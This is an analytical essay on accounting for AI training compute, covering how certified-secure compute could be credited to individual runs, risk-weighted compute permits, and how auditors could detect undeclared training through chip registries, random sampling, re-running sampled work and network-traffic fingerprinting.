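If the boundary covers the whole company, the provider can credit run A with work from any of its buildings. This suits a provider whose software moves jobs between sites automatically, and it helps a company that can't afford to audit everything at once. Straub and colleagues warn that in climate accounts, a wide boundary lets companies improve only their cheapest sites and market the result everywhere. An AI provider might likewise audit the centre that serves users, because that is easier, and use the credits for models it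 trains somewhere else.

With a boundary around each site, run A can count as certified only the 1 × 10^26 FLOP it performed in the audited centre. Its certified share is 20% even under free attribution, because all the work in that building is certified. A site boundary would leave the provider some choice in attribution only if the auditor had approved one hall of a building but not another.

For other purposes, regulators have good reason to draw the boundary widely. A US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure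 of chip speed. That is roughly 760 H100s. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions. If the rule looked at each building separately, an operator could stay under the limit by spreading the chips out. A limit on compute therefore needs a wide boundary, although a credit needs a narrow one to prevent pooling. The rule also still covers US-origin parts after a manufacturer has built them into a foreign product, so mixing doesn't avoid it.

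A quarterly period fits the way companies bill and report, but a training run can continue past the end of a quarter. If run A continued into the next quarter and did another 5 × 10^26 FLOP, all in the unaudited centre, its final share would be 10%. The provider should therefore call the 20% provisional and issue a final figure only when the run ends.

Surplus credits should expire. Suppose the provider saved all 4 × 10^26 of its credits, and the audited centre then failed its next inspection. If credits never expired, the provider could use them to certify 100% of a new 4 × 10^26 FLOP run in that building. A plastics company can save credits because the bio-naphtha it used last quarter replaced fossil naphtha, but the locks and guards a data centre had last quarter don't protect the weights it holds now.

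### Caps, idle chips and inference

A rule-writer who accepts a company-wide boundary can still cap the credit on each run. Capping every run at the provider's average gives proportional attribution. A cap of 60% would let run A take 3 × 10^26 FLOP of credit and leave 1 × 10^26 for the others, but it's hard to see what would justify that number. Capping a run's credit at the amount of work it did in the audited centre best supports a claim about that run.

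The usual argument for a looser cap is that the customer who pays for the improvement should get the credit. In a data centre, the provider can often give that customer actual certified compute. It could have moved run C to the unaudited building and used the space for run A, which would have made the 80% figure true. Splitting a large run between buildings can slow it down, and run C's customers might object to moving. But if the provider decides the swap isn't worth the trouble, it shouldn't report 80% as though it had made the swap.

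Any proportional division of credit should follow FLOP rather than revenue. Straub and colleagues list both physical and economic ways to divide credit in climate accounts. If credit were divided by revenue, giving run A's developer a discount would lower the run's certified share even though no job had moved.

If auditors award grades instead of a simple pass, the provider could also add them together, claiming grade 5 for a grade 2 building and a grade 3 building. When the grade measures protection against theft, a run should carry the lowest grade of any building it used.

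Idle chips should earn no credit, just as the cracker's operator earns none for losses. An account that counts FLOP gives them none, but an account in chip-hours would credit empty capacity. Under either account, a provider could still run pointless calculations to earn credits. On chips that would otherwise be idle, 10^26 FLOP of such calculations uses about 69,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, which costs roughly $3.5 million at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the certificate price above, the provider could sell the credits for twice that. So only work on a declared job for a customer or an internal project should qualify.

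Inference, running a finished model for its users, accounts for three quarters of the audited work in the example. It deserves credit because the servers that do it hold the model's weights and the users' data, but using that credit for a training run is harder to defend.

A designer can prevent this by treating training and inference as separate groups. The training group has 7 × 10^26 FLOP of work, of which 1 × 10^26 is certified. Proportional attribution then gives runs A and B about 14% each, and free attribution gives run A at most 20%. Run C keeps its 100%. Run A's maximum matches the physical record partly by chance, because the provider could still credit run A with 20% if run B had done the audited training work instead.

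The two groups are distinct because an hour spent answering users is no longer available for training, even if the chips were interchangeable before anyone assigned them. Gan cites research showing that cloud providers can tell training from inference. Companies may still object that the groups are artificial. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Reinforcement learning needs a special rule, because a model generates its practice attempts by inference. Those attempts belong in the training group, since they exist only to change the weights.

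### Transfer, retirement and wording

The account can produce either a statement attached to one run or a certificate that can be sold separately. A statement can accompany the weights when the developer moves or licenses them. A separate certificate could raise money for audits, but the buyer should use it only to claim that they support audited capacity, because adding it to run A's share produces the impossible 100%.

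When the provider issues a statement, it should retire the credits behind it. The registry entry would give the run, its dates, the amount of credit and the hash of the final weights, so nobody could use the credits again or attach the statement to another model. The registry should also be able to withdraw a statement. If an auditor discovers in May that the building's access logs were false in February, run A's customers need to know, because they may still be using the model.

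*Governing Through the Cloud* argues that compute providers should keep records for policymakers, verify their customers' activities, secure AI systems, and enforce rules. The provider has to make the first entries because it has the logs. But it profits from a high certified share, so an independent recordkeeper should control the list of issued and retired credits.

An accurate statement for run A could read: "This run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 20% of it in a data centre with a valid security audit and 80% in one without. The audit did not cover the training data or the model's behaviour." The provider could separately report that 40% of its computing that quarter was in an audited centre. Purchased compute certificates should appear on a separate line after the physical record, just as Straub and colleagues want companies to report physical emissions first.

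### Plastics safeguards rewritten for compute

The European Commission's rules for drinks bottles contain several limits that a compute account could copy. The last column of the table shows the highest share the provider could claim for run A if it applied each rule alone, with free attribution and a company-wide boundary wherever the rule allows them.

| Rule for plastics | Equivalent rule for compute | Run A's maximum |
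|---|---|---|
| The account may never go negative | A credit exists only after the work is done and logged, in a centre whose audit was valid at the time | 80% |
| Credit may go only to outputs that a feasible process could make from the input | Credit may go only to a run that could have used the certified chips at the time they did the work | 60%, if run A lasted only the first 60 days |
| Credits may not move between sites | A run may carry credit only for work it did in the audited building | 20% |
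| No reallocation where the proportions are known | If a log shows where the run took place, the log decides | 20% |

The ban on overdrafts carries over almost unchanged. Suppose run A finished on day 60 and its developer wanted to release the model immediately. If run C had progressed steadily, the audited centre would have done only 3 × 10^26 FLOP by then, including run A's own share. A statement of 80% would rely on 1 × 10^26 FLOP of work that the centre hadn't done yet. Compute logs record times precisely, so this rule is easier to enforce in a data centre than in a chemical plant.

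The feasible-route rule gives 60% because run C did a third of its work after run A had finished, and that compute couldn't have gone into run A. An auditor could also check whether the chips had enough memory and fast enough connections for the training job. The rule excludes the most absurd claims but is still a poor substitute for a log.

Article 6 of the European Commission's Decision generally reserves mass balance for outputs whose proportions are unknown. A compute account that copied this rule would use the physical record for run A, and mass balance only where logs were missing. The designer would then have to stop providers from losing logs on purpose, perhaps by giving unlogged work no credit.

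Despite the ban on transfers between sites, a plastics company can still ship credited material with its documents. Similarly, if a developer moves half-trained weights out of the audited centre, the weights' record should go with them, showing 1 × 10^26 FLOP of audited work and the date they left.

Avellar and Grunewald propose something similar for the chips themselves. They would check exports by following a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records, a method they compare to chain-of-custody checks on sustainable commodities. Those documents could help show which chips are in the audited building, but they can't show which run used them.

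### Permits weighted by risk

Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes a different kind of account, in which developers need permits for their largest training runs. The World Economic Forum published the article in February 2026 and describes Christoph as an economist and a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School.

A regulator would first decide which runs are "high-stakes", based on their compute and on signs of what the models can do. It would then cap the total compute available for such runs in a given period and issue permits measured in units of compute, at least partly by auction. Independent evaluations would inform a risk multiplier for each developer. The stronger its safeguards and the lower the risk of misuse, the fewer permits the developer would need.

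Christoph doesn't give figures, so suppose one permit costs $10 million and covers 10^26 FLOP at a multiplier of 1. Run A would need 4 permits, costing $40 million, at a multiplier of 0.8, and 7.5 permits, costing $75 million, at a multiplier of 1.5. The developer would have a financial reason to spend up to $35 million on better safeguards, as long as the evaluators recognised them.

Developers could trade permits, so those who can make the most money from a large run would tend to buy them. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the system. If an audit has a 10% chance of catching a developer that fails to buy $50 million of permits, the penalty has to exceed $500 million for cheating to lose money on average.

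The multiplier also changes how much compute the cap allows. If the regulator issues 20 permits and every developer has a multiplier of 0.8, they can use 25 × 10^26 FLOP between them. That may be what the regulator wants, since the permits then limit an estimate of risk rather than raw compute. But if evaluators become more generous each year, total compute can grow without anyone voting to raise the cap. The EU carbon market, Christoph's own model, had a comparable problem in its early years, when governments issued too many permits and the price crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and Christoph reports that the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%, although other climate policies have contributed.

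Christoph acknowledges the limits of the comparison, writing that "compute is not harm" and that permits would be only one layer of regulation. Regulators would struggle to define a high-stakes run, developers might split their work to stay below the threshold, and governments might use the monitoring system to spy on private companies. A developer could split run A into six equal jobs of about 0.83 × 10^26 FLOP each, and a regulator with a simple threshold of 10^26 FLOP would require no permits. To prevent this, the regulator would have to count linked jobs as one run, much as the US export rule counts linked data centres together.

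The multiplier is harder to set, because evaluators would have to turn their judgement of a developer's safeguards into a number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, less closely tied to it than a model's capabilities are, and advises against using compute thresholds to decide directly which risks are acceptable. Multiplying that proxy by an uncertain score doesn't make it precise. Permits for a dangerous fine-tuning job of 10^20 FLOP would cost only $100 at the price above, even with a multiplier of 10, so a permit system would still need mandatory reviews for small runs in dangerous fields.

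Some market proposals for compute have goals other than safety. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose market incentives for efficiency, because they think the race for scale has shut out academics and smaller companies and increased environmental harm. A developer could do well under such a scheme by training a dangerous model efficiently. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a system of permission instead of a market. Only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems, and governments could make access to the newest chips depend on taking part.

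Permits avoid the main problem with free attribution because they grant a right to use compute and don't describe anything that has happened. If run A's developer sells a spare permit, the buyer may do more training, but the sale doesn't make any claim about run A false. Similarly, a fishing boat that buys another boat's quota may catch more cod, but the purchase doesn't imply that its nets are safer for dolphins.

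The risk multiplier, however, depends on facts about the developer's safeguards, so developers must not be allowed to sell it. If a developer with a multiplier of 1.5 could buy a competitor's 0.8, it would pay less for the same dangerous run. The regulator should also forbid developers from advertising permits as a safety certificate, because a run can have all the permits it needs and still have poor safeguards. Run A, for example, could need 7.5 permits because the evaluators thought its safeguards were poor and gave it a multiplier of 1.5.

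## Auditing the account for undeclared compute

Suppose a cloud provider claims that every large training run in its cluster passed a safety review. To check this, an auditor has to look for runs that the provider never entered in the account, and the plastics industry's method is little help in finding them.

A plastics account starts from a known quantity of bio-naphtha and assigns it to products. The main risk is that the company overstates that quantity. If the cracker's operator forgets to record a delivery, it loses some credit and nobody is misled. A developer with a dangerous training run has the opposite incentive, to leave the run out of the account. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this kind of omission for decades, and their accounts are a better model for detecting it.

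### How nuclear inspectors look for missing material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. A plant that handles plutonium has to measure its stock regularly and calculate the *material unaccounted for*:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

For example, a plant might start a quarter with 500 kg of plutonium, receive 2,000 kg, ship 1,900 kg and measure 592 kg at the end. According to its records, 600 kg should be left, so 8 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb.

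A gap like this can arise without theft, because plutonium sticks to pipes, leaves with the waste and is hard to measure in solution. At plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1%. On 2,000 kg that is 20 kg, so a difference of 8 kg is unremarkable. If that 20 kg is one standard deviation, a loss has to be about 3.3 times as large, or 66 kg, for inspectors to have a 95% chance of noticing it with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

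In 2003 the Japanese government disclosed a similar shortfall at the Tokai reprocessing plant, where 206 kg of plutonium, about 3% of the total, was unaccounted for after 25 years of operation. A recalculation attributed most of the gap to waste and radioactive decay but left 59 kg unexplained. Because accounts can have gaps like this, inspectors also use seals, cameras and visits.

### The same sum for chips

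An auditor can balance a stock of chips the same way, and much more accurately, because chips can be counted. If a site starts with 40,000 chips, receives 12,000 and ships out 2,000, it should have 50,000. If the auditor counts 49,600, 400 are missing.

The work that chips do is different because nobody can store it. If a chip sits idle on Tuesday, that computing is gone by Wednesday. There is no opening or closing stock, so the formula becomes:

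unaccounted compute = what the chips could have done − idle time − declared and verified work

A cluster of 100,000 chips that can each perform up to 10^15 FLOP per second could do about 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the auditor's figures are off by 5% of that total, the error is 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 in the California and New York laws. The auditor could rule out an undeclared run that reaches the state threshold, but not a smaller one that reaches the EU's. To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP, the error would have to be below 1.3% of the total.

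Even this may be too optimistic, because it treats 5% as the largest possible error. If 5% is one standard deviation, as in the plutonium example, the smallest undeclared run the auditor could reliably detect is about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds all three thresholds.

Cluster size matters too, because the legal thresholds are fixed while the error grows with the number of chips. A 5% error is 10^25 FLOP for about 26,000 chips and 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP for a million. To support the same claim, an auditor therefore needs more accurate measurements for a very large provider than for a small one.

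Keeping the error to 5% would also be hard if the account measured FLOP. A cluster that runs only declared work at 40% of its peak speed does 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the other 60% of its capacity isn't hidden work. The auditor therefore has to estimate how fast the declared work should have run. Even Meta's own figure for the speed of Llama 3.1's training, as a share of peak, was a range five percentage points wide. In this cluster, five percentage points of peak capacity is again 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

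Counting chip-hours avoids part of this problem, because a chip waiting for data is still assigned to a declared job. The figures in this example are invented.

| Entry for the quarter | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity of 100,000 chips over 90 days | 216.0 |
| Idle or under repair | 16.2 |
| Declared and verified training | 120.0 |
| Declared and verified inference | 72.0 |
| Unaccounted for | 7.8 |

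The remainder is only 3.6% of capacity, but at 40% of peak speed, those 7.8 million chip-hours are enough for a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The usage audits that Avellar and Grunewald propose could supply many of these entries, but somebody still has to check that the declared jobs were what the provider said they were.

### Four questions and six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and four co-authors, 2025) divides that checking into four questions. It covers agreements between rival states and computing on the scale of thousands of chips running for months. Baker and his co-authors also point out that narrower rules need fewer checks. The table applies that idea to three claims somebody might make about safety review.

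| Question | "This run was reviewed" | "Every large run in this cluster was reviewed" | "No large run anywhere went unreviewed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the declared work happen as declared? | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Does that work have the required property? | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Did known clusters do anything undeclared? | | Needed | Needed |
| Do undeclared clusters exist? | | | Needed |

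A certificate for one run is much easier to support than a claim about a whole cluster, since it doesn't depend on what the other chips were doing. For wider claims, Baker and colleagues note that the system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. Excellent records for known clusters do little to support a claim about all the compute in the world if the auditor has little chance of finding an unknown cluster.

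They propose six largely independent "layers" of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully built, could answer all four questions on its own.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep signed traces of their own activity | Insecure chips may need replacing, and the other side may not trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
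| Physical sensors | Meters and similar devices test whether the chips' activity fits the declared work | Estimates from outside the chip are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know, and on their loyalties |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff within an agreed scope | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments gather their own evidence | Other countries can't easily check it |

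If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation and the layers were independent, the six together would catch 98% of violations. Nobody has measured the real chances, and the technical layers still need a lot of research. Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could get around the technical layers until that research is done.

The three layers that rely on people could start sooner. Large models involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini, and those lists probably leave out people such as data centre staff. But Baker and colleagues warn that the number of people needed could fall as AI automates the work, so these layers may weaken as models become more capable.

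### Checking a random sample

An auditor can't repeat all the work of a large cluster, but a small random sample is surprisingly powerful. If a share *f* of the workloads is undeclared and the auditor checks *n* independent random samples, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

| Samples checked | Chance of a catch if 1% is undeclared | Chance of a catch if 0.1% is undeclared |
|---|---|---|
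| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | more than 99.9% | 95% |

If a fraction *f* of workloads is undeclared, an auditor needs about 3 ÷ *f* random samples for a 95% chance of catching at least one. When *f* is 1%, that is about 300 samples, whether there are a million workloads or a billion.

An auditor is far more likely to catch a very large training run by sampling random chip-hours than by sampling random jobs. The run might be a single job among 100,000, so a random sample of jobs would almost certainly miss it. In the cluster above, a run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% of peak speed takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 3.2% of the total. A random sample of 92 chip-hours therefore has a 95% chance of including at least one from the run. The quarterly sum could easily miss the same run because its error is 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

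All this assumes that the auditor can sample undeclared work. If the auditor picks samples from the provider's list of declared jobs, a job missing from the list will never be picked, however many entries the auditor checks. The auditor should instead pick a random chip from the chip registry and a random time, then ask the provider to prove what that chip was doing, even if the provider says it was idle.

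The formula also assumes that a check always detects undeclared work when that work is sampled. If it does so only half the time, the probability that 300 samples catch a 1% share falls from 95% to 78%.

### Re-running the sampled work

The auditor can test a declaration by repeating the calculation and comparing the results. For training, the provider would have to save the weights often enough for the auditor to restart near the sampled moment. Repeating one minute of work on 16,000 chips takes about 267 chip-hours. Ninety-two such checks would take about 25,000 chip-hours, or 0.01% of the cluster's quarterly capacity, and would cost about $50,000 at $2 per chip-hour. This rough estimate leaves out staff, storage and a secure place to do the work.

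A comparison is useful only if honestly declared work gives a predictable result. Chips round their results, so the order of additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. An auditor who gets 101 where the provider reported 100 can't tell whether the declaration was false.

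Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found this problem largely solvable for inference. Repeated runs on ordinary software matched to the last bit when they used the same model, chip type, software versions, number format, batch size (the number of requests processed together) and division of work between chips. The exception was some compressed models, where the software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

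Most of these settings stay fixed while a model is in use, so the provider mainly has to record one extra number for each batch, the batch size. The auditor may not need the same chips as the provider. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and exactly reproduced the results that a model with four billion parameters gave on several types of Nvidia chip.

With exact matching, a result either passes or fails, so auditors don't have to judge whether it is "close enough". These experiments covered only inference, so they don't establish whether the same holds for training.

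### Recording what the provider didn't declare

An auditor can sample undeclared work only if something other than the provider's own job list records it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early design in which software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights held in its memory. The developer would keep a full record of each training run, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips to check that the recorded training would have produced the saved weights. Supply-chain monitoring would account for every chip.

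Shavit acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might lack the necessary security features. The number of chips without them has presumably grown a lot since then, which helps explain why later designs put the recording equipment outside the chips.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, describes a system that records network traffic and re-runs random samples of the computing work. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, and is meant for an agreement between governments that distrust each other, such as the United States and China.

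Devices on the cables around a group of servers would hash the data going in and out. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the data centre's operator would keep the data. Later, the verifier would pick some hashes at random. The operator would have to put the matching data into a sealed computing facility inside the data centre, where at least three sets of computers would re-run the work, including one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. No result would leave the facility unless the computers agreed.

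If the operator couldn't produce the matching data, it would fail the check outright. If the data matched its hash but the re-run produced a different result, the two sides would have to investigate, since the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault.

Cankaya expects that aggregate totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to guard against secret AI development or use. Totals are also little help in checking whether a developer followed rules such as testing every model before deploying it. Cankaya's design therefore aims to identify each individual piece of work. The limits of totals are a strong argument against relying on a balance alone for safety review, because even a perfect account of 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP wouldn't show which models passed their tests.

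The system is still a working draft open to correction, and Cankaya lists many unsolved engineering problems. Recording training is harder than recording inference because it requires either a boundary around the whole training cluster or devices that can handle the much heavier traffic between its chips.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give a more detailed design for the recording device, which would sit between the data centre and the outside world. Glass splitters in the optical cables would send the same signal to both parties, so neither would have to trust the other's processors. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Nobody has tested the full design on real equipment. The device also records only traffic that crosses the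 boundary, so inspectors would have to check that no other connection exists.

A power meter is no substitute for such records. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power draw alone might not rule out hidden work larger than a machine's entire declared capacity. The tightest additional restrictions it considered reduced the possible hidden work to about 6% of that capacity.

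### What sampling and storage would cost

Cankaya wants the whole monitoring system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, so that it is politically and commercially acceptable. The paper estimates what sampling would cost if zero-knowledge proofs replaced the sealed facility, for a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. Existing software takes about 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters.

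At that speed, 100 chips, or 0.05% of the fleet, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. Cankaya estimates that the same assurance for a model 100 times larger would take 1,000 chips, or 0.5% of the fleet, if the compute required keeps growing more slowly than the model, as it has so far.

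The overheads are small, but 0.028% of 17 billion requests a day is still nearly five million. Sampling at this rate can show that rule-breaking isn't widespread, but not that nobody asked the model for help with a weapon. The estimates also cover only inference.

Storage looks cheap too. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping usage data for a month adds around 0.01% to the cost of running a large model. Recording complete network traffic takes more space, because a chatbot may send each fragment of text with about 200 bytes of overhead, but Cankaya and colleagues say storage would still be a negligible share of a data centre's costs.

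Privacy may be the harder problem, since the stored data can include medical records or company secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest storing the data only briefly, or letting large customers keep their own data and produce it on request.

### Clusters that nobody has registered

None of these checks covers a data centre that the auditor doesn't know about. To cover such sites, governments would need a registry of each chip, its owner and its location. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements and finds that seven include a registry of chip locations.

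Public information already shows who owns many of the world's frontier AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. An auditor couldn't close a worldwide account with that many chips missing, even if the unknown owners aren't hiding anything.

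The chips' locations are less well known. Epoch AI has identified data centres that house about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. Most sites with at least 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 can be detected if nobody hides them, but smaller sites are much harder to find. A site with 10,000 such chips can reach the EU's threshold in about a month, and a smaller one can reach it by running for longer, so searching for buildings isn't enough to enforce the threshold.

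Tracking chips from the factory looks more promising than searching for secret data centres, and Scher and Thiergart also prefer it. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and the memory they use, so inspectors could record each chip before it is sold. If every new chip went into the registry, governments would have to search for unregistered ones only once, when the agreement began.

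On a given visit, inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of counting every one. If 400 of the 50,000 chips on a site's list were missing, checking 300 randomly chosen serial numbers would have a 91% chance of revealing at least one missing chip. US export rules already require some approved data centre operators to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest the government could extend these requirements to other operators.

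They also describe checking a chip's location between visits by timing its reply to a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip can't be more than 500 km away if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and think it could be in use within about a year. They also suggest a simpler check, which is to ask the owner at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen chips.

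### Which checks could start now

Scher and Thiergart assessed the feasibility of many of these methods in November 2024. They had well-funded, skilled governments in mind, so their judgements are stricter than a commercial auditor would need.

| Method | Their judgement |
|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Could start immediately if governments allow access |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Likely to be effective, with strong precedents |
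| Limits on data flow between groups of chips, so that they can do inference but can't train efficiently together | Probably workable with minor changes to existing technology |
| A secure processor attached to each chip | One version could be ready in less than two years |
| Classifying work from outside measurements such as power use | Probably difficult, but more feasible with temporary access to the code |
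| Re-running part of the declared work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust, "a tall order" |

They thought that the vast majority of approaches needed years of research, and that it would be hard to prove a data centre had not done a large training run. The 2026 designs address some of these obstacles, notably the shortage of computers that both sides trust, but haven't yet removed them. Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors with more physical access can often make up for missing technology.

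A commercial auditor can make that access a condition of certification. Inspections, serial numbers, logs and a confidential reporting line for staff would be a reasonable start. The logs should be checked against independent evidence because false entries can still balance, as they did with the credits for biodiesel that never existed.

The auditor also needs a procedure for unclear results. Even with exact re-runs, faults will cause some mismatches. If one check in 10,000 fails by accident, a system that makes 11,000 checks a day will produce about one false alarm a day. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what typical false alarms look like. Baker and colleagues would begin with a request for clarification, then move to a focused investigation, for example by taking more samples from the suspicious site, and leave penalties for later.

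In the worked example, the auditor would first ask about the 7.8 million unaccounted chip-hours. Suppose the provider finds repair records that explain 6 million of them. The remaining 1.8 million could support at most 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, even at peak speed. If the other entries are accurate, the auditor could confirm that the cluster did no undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP that quarter. The auditor should carry the remainder forward, because the remainders from two such quarters could together support more than 10^25 FLOP. If the provider can't explain the 7.8 million, the auditor should refuse to certify the whole cluster, but could still certify any individual run with good records.
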